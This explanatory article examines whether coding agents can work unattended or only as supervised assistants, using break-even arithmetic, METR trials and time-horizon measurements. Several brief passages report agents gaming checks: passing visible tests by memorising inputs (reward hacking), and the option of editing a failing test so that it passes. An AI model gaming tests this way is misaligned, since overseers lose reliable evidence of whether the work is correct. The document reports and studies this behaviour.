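# Why language models can be useful to programmers without being able to do software work on their own

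## What is claimed, and how does assisting differ from working alone?

A language model is a program that learns to predict what comes next in large amounts of text and code, and is then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Programmers have used these models to write code since 2021, at first one line at a time and now often a whole change at once. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 31% of developers reported using AI agents. In a smaller follow-up in April 2026, 59% did, as Wu, Wermke and colleagues report in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Yet people still set the tasks, check the results and repair many of them. A common explanation is that the models are good assistants but unreliable when working alone, and some programmers add that this will stay true for a long time.

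Whether language models can do software work independently depends a good deal on what "independent" means. In supervised use, a person sets the task and checks the result before anything depends on it. In autonomous work, nobody corrects the program along the way or checks the result before it is used. The check separates the two, however long the program runs by itself. An agent can work all night without human input and still be in supervised use, provided somebody reviews the result before it goes live.

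Software work includes deciding what a program should do, writing the code, fitting it into code that other people wrote, and finding out whether it works. The programmer Simon Willison, in *What is agentic engineering?*, says the craft is in working out which code to write, since any problem has dozens of possible solutions with different tradeoffs.

### From completing lines to running commands

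A model handles text as tokens, which are whole numbers standing for words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it produces a likely next one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. In *How coding agents work*, Willison uses the example "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". Given the first line of a Python function for downloading a file, it will continue with the body in the same way. This process does not run the code. The model also keeps no memory between requests, so the surrounding software has to resend the whole conversation each time.

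Later training improves the model's predictions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure adjusts it to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Programming suits this method because many of its tasks are verifiable, meaning a program can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. The usual check is a test suite, a collection of small programs that automatically test whether code behaves as expected.

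The first widely used product was code completion. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Codex, the model behind the first version of GitHub's assistant Copilot in 2021. The editor sent the model some of the code around the cursor, the model proposed the next line or block, and the programmer accepted it or kept typing. Chat let programmers describe a function in English, copy the answer into a file, run it, and paste the error message back into the conversation, but they still had to move everything between the model and the computer themselves.

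A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, editing code, running commands and choosing its next step from the results. The harness is the software that runs this loop and gives the model tools, memory and permissions. Robbes and colleagues place the shift to coding agents in 2025, after models that write out long chains of reasoning arrived in late 2024 and laboratories improved their models' use of tools. In March 2025 Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, had 2.5 times as many users of code completion as of agents, and by April 2026 it had twice as many users of agents as of completion, according to InfoQ (2026). In *Meet the new Cursor*, the company's founders, Truell and Asif, wrote that agents now produce most of its code, but that engineers "are still micromanaging individual agents".

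### One small bug

In an invented example, an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, and a customer complains about being charged for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros. A programmer passes the complaint to an agent with access to the shop's repository, which holds the project's files and change history.

The harness puts the complaint into a prompt, together with general instructions and a list of tools. The model first outputs a request to search the repository for the word "delivery". The harness runs the search and adds the list of matching files to the prompt. The model then requests the most likely file, and the harness adds its text to the prompt. The bug is in that file, where the code makes delivery free when `total > 50`. The model next outputs an edit that replaces `>` with `>=`, followed by a command to run the test suite.

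One test fails because it requires a charge for express delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros, and the shop applies the same line of code to standard and express delivery. The failure message goes into the prompt. The agent could now make the tests pass either by changing the test or by splitting the rule so that only standard delivery becomes free at 50 euros. It splits the rule, reruns the tests, and they pass. It then opens a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can accept (merge), send back or reject.

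The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user without requesting another tool, as the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). So the model's output signals that the work is complete. The tests provide evidence only about what they cover. In the example, nobody said whether express delivery should be free at 50 euros. The agent took the answer from an old test that may have been wrong, whereas a new colleague might have asked.

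Bolin also describes a limit that matters more as tasks grow: the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens a model can use in one call. Every tool result lengthens the prompt, and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When the conversation passes a set length, OpenAI's Codex agent replaces it with a shorter version and continues from there.

### Who specifies, who checks, who answers

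Harnesses can be strict or loose. Robbes and colleagues describe permissions that always allow a tool, ask the person each time, or forbid it. Such settings, together with people's habits, lead to quite different degrees of delegation to the same model.

| Way of working | Who specifies | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The person, down to the function | The person, at each suggestion |
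| Chat | The person asks, the model proposes a block of code | The person, before using the block |
| Agent with step approval | The person sets the task, the agent picks the steps | The person, at sensitive commands and again at the end |
| Agent with final review | The person sets the task, the agent picks the steps | The person, at the pull request |
| Unattended delivery | The person sets a policy | Automatic checks first, a person's audit afterwards |

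Work is autonomous only if the agent delivers it unattended. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording evidence about what agents do, puts unattended delivery at the top of a five-level scale, where the agent may merge and deploy code within a policy. Much of the work that companies describe as autonomous falls short of this. At the payments company Stripe, for example, agents produce over 1,300 pull requests a week, but people still review them, according to a news report that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites. The report gives no measure of how thorough the review is.

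The choice of row is partly a design decision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer) and argues that a developer can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent can still have an approver. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats whether an action can be undone as a property of the action itself, regardless of who authorised it.

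In practice, people and agents share the work of specifying a task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions with the company's agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model classified each meaningful decision in the transcripts as the person's or the agent's. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to about ten actions. The study excludes non-interactive use, which accounts for a substantial share of activity and presumably involves the fewest human decisions.

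Responsibility for the result changes much less. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) read the documentation of four coding agents and eighteen policy documents from seven providers. An earlier study they build on found that providers' terms leave users responsible for the correctness of the output, however much of the work the agent did alone. Farrag and Saber found that Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion, but its documentation describes a product that does the evaluating and records the outcome as an approval. Nothing in the documentation they collected records whether the user did the checking that the terms require. They studied documents, so their findings do not show how often users skip it.

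### Three claims under one slogan

The claim that models can't do software work on their own can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The claim about present ability is that today's models fail too often to go unchecked, and it needs reassessing with each new model. The relevant evidence is the share of whole tasks that current agents finish without help, to a standard the code's owners would accept. Passing tests is a weaker standard. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion, 2026) cites work in which leading agents passed nearly all the tests they could see but failed hidden ones, in some cases because they had memorised the test inputs. Scoring well on a check without doing what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

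The stronger claim, about design, is that something in the way language models are built prevents independent work, so more of the same training will not help. A failure would support this claim if it persisted from one generation of models to the next while other failures shrank, and if researchers could trace it to a particular feature, such as the missing memory between requests. It would count against the claim if models of the same basic design could finish steadily longer tasks. However, the harness can make up for some of what the model lacks. Willison observes that language models do not learn from past mistakes but that coding agents can, if people update the agents' instructions and tools. Anyone who makes the claim about design therefore needs to say whether it covers the model alone or the model with everything around it.

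The claim about supervision, that people will keep checking capable models, could be true even if the other two were false. People may keep checking because mistakes can have serious consequences, because someone is liable, or because they do not trust what they cannot inspect. The relevant evidence is what people permit, what contracts require, and whether people check less as models improve, rather than benchmark results. Wu and colleagues cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers who accepted less autonomy from AI where they were responsible for the outcome. In their own survey of 203 users of coding agents, more than half of the answers about what would justify giving an agent more freedom mentioned limits on its actions, a way to see what it is doing, or a way to undo what it has done. Sion, however, argues that line-by-line review cannot keep pace with the volume of code agents produce,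 and that people will have to check evidence about the code instead.

Usage figures are easy to misread as measures of what a model can do. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much of the company's research and development its model Claude performs. In August Claude led about 26% of that work and did none of the measured work fully autonomously, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The zero might mean that Claude could not do the work alone, or that it was not allowed to. An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, gives some support to the second explanation. Among the longest Claude Code sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.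 Because the increase was smooth and did not jump when new models came out, the company inferred that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercised.

### Two statements from 2025

On 14 August 2025, the code editor company Zed published *Why LLMs Can't Really Build Software*, an essay by Conrad Irwin. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had come out that month. Irwin describes good engineers as repeating four steps: form a mental model of the requirements, write code to meet them, form a mental model of what the code does, then compare the two models and change the code or the requirements. He grants that language models write code well and can run tests, but says they cannot "maintain clear mental models". In his account, they proceed as if their code works, and when a test fails they guess whether to fix the code or the test, which is the choice in the delivery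 example. He blames this on models being bad at noticing missing context, giving too much weight to recent text, and making up details.

Zed's essay is mostly a claim about design, since Irwin thinks improvement will require a change in how models are "built and optimized". He hedges this claim by calling the problems "hopefully not insurmountable" and by saying that his conclusion holds "for now" and beyond a certain complexity. He reports no experiment and names no model, so the essay is best read as an experienced engineer's diagnosis, which can be tested on later models.

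In March 2025, Gu, Jain and colleagues had given a longer and more cautious account in *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*. They mention models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, as well as the coding agent Devin. They sort tasks by scope (a function, a self-contained unit, a whole project), by the difficulty of the reasoning, and by how much a person intervenes. They judged that most systems of the time worked at "a low to medium autonomy level" and assisted engineers. Even at the highest level of autonomy they describe, the AI may hand its work to a person for a final check, which would still be supervised use in the sense above.

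Two of the nine challenges they list are close to Irwin's complaint. Models did not understand how the parts of a large codebase fit together, and they could not plan a design around the ways a system might later grow. Another challenge is that requests leave out things developers customarily expect. When users of astropy, an astronomy library, asked for support for a new file format, developers would have expected code that both reads and writes it, but the models that attempted the task wrote only the code to read it. Gu said in MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025) that "code completion is the easy part".

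Irwin suspects the models' design, while Gu and colleagues mostly point to their training. The training data contained far more code generation than any other kind of software task, and reinforcement learning against tests rewards correct code even if it is badly made. Gu and colleagues' claim is about what models can do now. They propose better data, training and tools, and expect that high levels of automation "should be possible".

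Some of those repairs have since been made. Gu and colleagues wrote that most AI coding systems of their day did not call tools at all, and a year later Willison treated tool calls as the defining feature of an agent. Evaluators now measure models by time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon, for example, is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in 2026 the evaluator METR put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, near the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure.

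Zed's own practice also changed. In a later post, online by February 2026, Zed described agents as part of the team's daily work. Its author still found that agents push on when a situation is unclear and leave tasks half-finished, and still wanted a person to approve every line before release. The reason given for requiring approval, though, was "Your name is on the code," which concerns who is responsible for the result.

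## How can a tool that often fails still save programmers time?

An agent is often worth using even if a programmer has to approve every line, because reading a change usually takes much less time than writing one. The programmer loses a few minutes rejecting a bad attempt but saves perhaps two hours by accepting a good one. The agent can therefore fail quite often and still save time overall, provided somebody catches the failures quickly.

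### The break-even calculation

Suppose a task takes a programmer 120 minutes by hand, while describing it to an agent takes 5 minutes and reviewing the result takes 15. These figures are invented, and other values follow. Let p be the probability that the agent gets the task right. Assume for now that review catches every failure, and that after a failure the programmer discards the agent's work and does the whole task by hand.

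The programmer always spends 5 + 15 = 20 minutes and, with probability 1 − p, another 120. Delegating beats working by hand when the expected total is below 120 minutes:

20 + 120(1 − p) < 120, so p > 20/120, or about 17%.

An agent that succeeds half the time brings the average down to 80 minutes, a saving of a third.

Now suppose nobody reviews the work. A failure gets into use, and finding it, undoing the damage and doing the task properly costs 600 minutes in all. The expected total is 5 + 600(1 − p). That beats working by hand once p is above about 81%, but working by hand is the wrong comparison, since the programmer could also delegate and review. Skipping the review is the better choice only when

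5 + 600(1 − p) < 20 + 120(1 − p), so 480(1 − p) < 15, and p > 1 − 15/480, or about 97%.

When an agent's success rate is between 17% and 97%, delegating the task and checking the result takes the least time on average. If the agent is right nine times in ten, the task takes an average of 32 minutes with review and 65 without, because the 15 minutes saved by skipping each review don't make up for the occasional 600-minute failure. This agent is very useful as an assistant, but not yet reliable enough to leave unchecked.

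### What moves the thresholds

Whether delegating saves time depends heavily on a few quantities. Let d be the minutes spent delegating, r the minutes spent reviewing, H the minutes needed to do the task by hand, and F the minutes lost to an uncaught failure. Let c be the share of failures that review catches. With review, a failure adds an average of K = cH + (1 − c)F minutes. Delegating with review is faster on average than working by hand when p is above 1 − (H − d − r)/K, and skipping review is faster than reviewing when p is above 1 − r/(F − K). If review catches every failure (c = 1), these conditions reduce to the two results above.

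| Change to the example | Success rate above which delegating with review beats working by hand | Success rate above which skipping review beats reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 97% |
| Review takes 5 minutes | 8% | 99% |
| Review takes 60 minutes | 54% | 88% |
| An uncaught failure costs 6,000 minutes | 17% | 99.7% |
| Review catches 80% of failures | 54% | 96% |
| Review catches 80%, and an uncaught failure costs 6,000 minutes | 92% | 99.7% |

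Slower review narrows the range in which checking is worthwhile, raising the lower threshold and lowering the upper one. The two meet at about 81% when review takes 92 minutes, and if it takes any longer, reviewing is never the fastest option. When a change takes almost as long to read as to write, a programmer has good reason to do the job by hand, but also a strong temptation to accept the change without review.

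The time lost to a failure matters mainly when deciding whether to skip review. Alenezi (2026) observes in *From Determinism to Delegation* that a 94% success rate may be acceptable in one setting and unusable in another. In the example, unreviewed work at 94% takes 41 minutes on average if an uncaught failure wastes 600 minutes, and 365 minutes if it wastes 6,000. If an uncaught failure wastes no more than 135 minutes, as with a script that somebody will run once and delete, reviewing is never worth the 15 minutes it takes.

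Missed failures weaken the case for supervised use the most. If the reviewer misses one failure in five, the agent has to succeed 54% of the time, rather than 17%, before delegating saves time. If failures also take very long to fix, it has to succeed 92% of the time. An unreliable agent can therefore be a good assistant only if its reviewer is fairly reliable.

That assumption can fail without anybody noticing. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare practice's software that an operator with no formal training built through coding agents. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so it left out checks that never ran. This single case doesn't establish what share of failures go unnoticed in general, but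 each of these faults would lower c while making it look high.

Some of the simplifications understate the benefit of delegating. A failed attempt usually leaves the programmer with something useful, such as the right file or half a solution. If finishing the job after a failure takes under 100 minutes instead of 120, delegating with perfect review saves time even when the agent never gets the whole task right. The calculation also treats the programmer's own code as flawless, which makes working by hand look better than it is.

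Other simplifications make delegation look better than it is. Programmers sometimes keep trying after a bad attempt, and spending an hour rewording the request before starting over would raise the 17% threshold to 44%. The 20 minutes also exclude any time the programmer spends idle while waiting for the agent.

### METR's 2025 trial

METR tried to measure the gain directly in a randomised trial that ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers from major open-source projects picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, breaking large projects into pieces of an hour or two. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools available. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

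Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 2% to 39% longer, as METR (2026) restated in *We are changing our developer productivity experiment design*. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they still believed it had saved them 20%.

For these developers, using the tools available then, prompting, reviewing and repairing together took longer than doing the work by hand. They knew their projects well, which made their work by hand fast and harder for the tools to improve on. The slowdown result is now out of date, since several generations of models have come out since. The misjudgement is more worrying because it was the developers' error rather than the tools'. Even with their experience, they thought the tools had sped them up on work they had just done, so a programmer's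 feeling that a tool saves time is weak evidence that it does.

### Why the follow-up could not settle the matter

METR began a second trial in August 2025, after many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It used the same method as the first trial and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Ten of its 57 developers had also taken part in the first trial.

In February 2026 METR reported that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks these estimates probably understate the time saved, and that the data are only very weak evidence of how much had changed since early 2025.

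Developers had begun to refuse to work without AI, and some would not join a study that asked them to do half their tasks without it. Among those who did join, between 30% and 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Holding back such tasks kept large time savings out of the data.

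METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so refusing meant giving up less money. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. People who ran several agents at once often worked on something unrelated while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, and that the true gain was likely larger than the raw data suggest. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on developers' expectations about the tasks they withheld, and in the first trial such expectations were badly wrong.

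In an outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimates a 6% speed-up from AI across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had predicted, before random assignment, would be substantially shorter with AI. For the developer who seemed to gain most, the estimate was 25%. Developers could apparently pick out the tasks on which AI would help more, even if they misjudged how much. If so, the tasks they kept out of the trial were probably also better than average for AI.

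In the break-even calculation, p is the chance of success on the task in hand, so a programmer who chooses tasks well can still gain from an agent whose average success rate over all tasks is below the threshold. A trial that allows AI on a random half of the submitted tasks captures the effect of this choice on those tasks, since developers may decide not to use the tool even where it is allowed, but it cannot capture the effect on tasks they never submit.

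### A fixed task and two models

Researchers can get around the refusals by giving everyone AI and varying the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this method. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

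The design removes two of the earlier problems, because participants did not have to give up AI and could not hold back the tasks that suited it. Counting only active human time helps with the third, because the hours an agent runs alone are not added to the total.

The 1.8 compares one model with another, so it does not measure the gain over working without AI, and multiplying it by the results of the earlier trials would be a mistake. It also comes from a single task, which was favourable because timing the script shows whether it has become faster. Much of the checking is therefore quick and dependable, so r is small and c is high. A change to a payment system, where a mistake might surface only months later, has neither advantage. Still, the pilot indicates that replacing one 2026 model with another can nearly halve the human time that some technical work needs, so estimates from 2025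 are a poor guide to present gains.

### Finishing the task without understanding the code

A programmer may need only fifteen minutes of review to decide whether to accept a change that would have taken two hours to write. But they may not learn the code as well as they would have by writing the change themselves, and they may need that knowledge for the next task.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested this with 54 computer science students. Each student had up to 50 minutes to build a web version of tic-tac-toe in which players place two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that had no access to their code and offered only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April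 2025.

The students then answered twelve questions about their own code, seeing only short extracts from it. They had to recall which elements they had used, explain what pieces of the code were for, and predict what would happen if those pieces changed. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add another way of winning, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone had only the chatbot to help with this last task. Only 16% said they had expected to have to extend their code.

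The students with the agent finished the game faster and met more of its requirements. They scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, which researchers usually count as a large difference. The two groups scored about the same on the final task, so most of the early advantage had gone.

Balepur and colleagues attribute this to two effects that roughly cancelled out. The agent's users had better code to build on, which helped them extend it, but they understood it less well, which made extending it harder. When the analysis controls for the quality of the first version, the chatbot users do better at extending it.

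Careful review seems to have helped somewhat. Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, while those who accepted changes just by sending the next request averaged 62%. But these groups had only seven and six people, and the careful reviewers had also scored higher on an initial web programming quiz. Even the careful reviewers averaged less than the chatbot group. One agent user wrote, "I didn't have to think at all." The agent's users still preferred it, even though they knew they understood their code less.

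The experiment is a limited guide to professional work. The participants were students, the program was a toy, the model is old, and the agent was compared with a restricted chatbot, not with working unaided. The students also did the last task without the agent, whereas a professional would normally have one for the next change too. But a programmer with an agent still has to judge what it produces, and one who does not understand the existing code will probably miss more of the agent's mistakes. That would lower c, and the break-even point is very sensitive to c.

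The size of the loss also matters. At an 80% success rate, delegating with review takes 44 minutes on average in the example and saves 76. Poorer understanding of the code would outweigh that saving only if it added more than 76 minutes of work later. This could easily happen in a system that the same people maintain for years, but would rarely happen in a prototype.

### Time saved and software released

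Programmers change what they do when some tasks become faster, so even a perfect measurement of time saved on tasks would not show how much more they get done. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer with an eight-hour day. Before AI, the engineer writes four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but does not speed up documents. The engineer still divides the day equally between the two, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

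The gain can be measured in two ways. The work done in an eight-hour day without AI would now take six hours, a gain of 33%. The work now done in a day with AI would have taken twelve hours without it, a gain of 50%. Under METR's assumptions, the gain in value lies between these two figures. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

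The gaps between the three figures grow as the tool improves. When pull requests become five times faster to write and documents take as long as before, the figures are 67% for the old work, 124% for value and 200% for the new work. Someone who reports working three times as fast may be right about the work they now do, which includes tasks they would never have bothered with before. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that someone takes on only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time saved on it would suggest.

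People seem to be partly aware of the difference. METR (2026) asked users of AI tools about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the gain in value at between 1.4 and 2 times. These are self-reports, with the weaknesses that the 2025 trial exposed.

How far faster coding raises a person's output also depends on whether more code can make up for less of everything else. METR (2026), in a July note about AI researchers, expresses this in a formula:

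U = [βg^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

Here U is the overall gain, β is the share of time spent coding before AI, and g is how many times faster coding has become. The term σ measures how easily code can substitute for other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results.

Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster. If the researcher needs code and other work in fixed proportions (σ = 0), overall output rises only 1.8 times, because the other work takes as long as before. With σ = 1, an intermediate case where the formula reduces to g^β, output rises 2.8 times. With σ = 2, when extra code is a good substitute for other work, it rises 4.5 times. The same eightfold speedup can therefore raise output by very different amounts for people with different jobs. METR does not know which value of σ fits AI research and tries a range of them.

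In a team, the programmer who delegates a task saves the two hours, but a colleague often has to do the 15 minutes of review. If the programmer goes from four pull requests a day to eight, the colleague's reviewing grows from one hour a day to two. If the colleague has only one hour to spare, four pull requests a day get reviewed, and the team releases no more than before.

Company data show a similar but less extreme pattern. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms using some 300 million records of coding activity, work tickets and calendar events. Because the firms adopted AI at different times, the researchers could separate the effect of adoption from general trends. Coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over to software output or employment. For agents, they attribute the shortfall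 to review, which took longer and involved more comments, with reviewers sending back a larger share of changes for revision.

The design is weaker than a randomised trial because firms choose when to adopt and may change other things at the same time. But it covers what happens to a change after its author has finished with it, which METR's trials leave out.

In a smaller study, *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) reports different results for review. The study followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after they began working with agents, and compared them with 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. The developers who began working with agents coded about as much as before, tested somewhat more, and wrote pull request descriptions that were 77% longer. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive,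 but so did reviews in the comparison group, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends rather than to agents.

Differences in the samples might explain why Chen and Stratton found slower reviews and Awan faster ones. Both changes make it harder to break even, because slower review adds time to every delegated task and more permissive review probably lets more of the 600-minute failures through.

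## How much software work can models finish without help?

The break-even calculation depends on p, the chance that an agent gets a task right. A model's p is high for short tasks whose results a program can check, and it falls as tasks get longer or harder to check. Two measurements from November 2026 differ widely. In METR's tests, leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At OpenAI, agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, unless somebody helped.

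### How METR measures a time horizon

By early 2025, models did well on exam-style questions but could not reliably do the work of a remote assistant. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed the time horizon as a measure that would be easier to relate to real work.

METR first times people on a set of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) combines tasks from two existing collections with 66 shorter ones added for the study. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. One of the longer tasks, which Understanding AI quotes, takes people about eight hours. The programmer has to write custom code for graphics chips to speed up a tool that deals with trades, without breaking any of its functions.

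The people METR times are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while testing the task.

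METR then runs the agent, following the procedure described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models. Staff choose a harness using a small set of practice tasks. The agent then attempts each task in the main set six times, within a limit on tokens and time, and a program scores the results. METR also searches the runs for reward hacking, and several people review the suspicious ones before settling the scores.

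The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. It can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives p = 50%. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve gives 80%.

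OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. These values imply that b is about 0.8, which gives predicted success rates of 86% on a 15-minute task, 66% on a one-hour task and 27% on an eight-hour task. GPT-5 would have succeeded about 53% of the time on the two-hour task in the break-even example. That is well above the 17% needed to make delegation worthwhile, but far below the 97% needed to skip review.

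METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. METR is therefore least able to measure the high success rates that matter most for autonomous work.

### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

An agent's two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR thinks of a thousand-hour task as work such as debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour problems would not count, since a thousand people could do them separately.

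The people whom METR times also know nothing about the project beforehand. They get the same instructions as the agent, so METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer. An engineer who has maintained the code for years might do the same job in much less time. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do two hours of that engineer's work.

The 50% is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A programmer who can recognise the tasks it always gets right can delegate them with much better odds than 50%. Rerunning the agent on a task it always fails wastes time.

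### From two hours to a working week

METR's estimates have risen quickly since 2025, and its tests have had trouble keeping up.

| Model | Estimate published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2025 | 92 or about 110 minutes, in two versions of the analysis |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, later corrected | About 12 hours |
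| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 16 hours or more |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026, on a new set of tasks | About a working week |

METR's David Rein explains the value for Opus 4.5 in AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode on the method. For Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the agent succeeded at nearly every task, which left few hard enough to show its limit. The human times for many of the longest tasks were also educated guesses. Cotra, who works at METR, advises against taking the 12 hours literally.

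In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection of tasks and re-estimated 14 models on it (METR, 2026). The new values mostly fell inside the earlier intervals. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the larger collection also had few tasks left that were hard enough to test the best models. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

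On 20 November, METR published results from a new collection of much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to a report in The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, each doubling took a little over six months.

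The values in the table fit the faster pace. The horizon rose from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to 40 hours in the fifteen months between the two publications. That is about 4.1 doublings, or one about every 3.6 months. This is only a rough check, because the tasks changed in between. In January 2026, Cotra had forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours.

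An agent that succeeded on half of 40-hour tasks, and whose success rate fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, would succeed on 92% of two-hour tasks. That would make it a very good assistant, but it would reach the 97% needed to skip review only on tasks of about half an hour or less. METR's tasks are also cleaner than most of the work in a company's repository.

### Criticisms of the measure

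One objection is that the result depends on a handful of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models at the time, so solving one or two more would raise a model's horizon noticeably. Most of those tasks involved cybersecurity puzzles or training machine learning models, skills that laboratories deliberately train for. A model could therefore improve faster on METR's tasks than on other software work, even if nobody set out to raise its score. METR has since added tasks twice to address the small sample, but adding more tasks of the same kinds would not remove the effect of this training.

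A second dispute is over METR's assumption that every doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for an agent by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose about as METR assumes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

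This weakens comparisons with the early models. It matters less for 50% horizons since 2025, which are all above half an hour. It affects the 80% horizons of mid-2025 more, because the best models scored between 20 and 25 minutes.

The human times are uncertain too. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even if only a few people finished it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less stable:

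- Counting the attempts at which people failed raised them by 28% to 47%.
- A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

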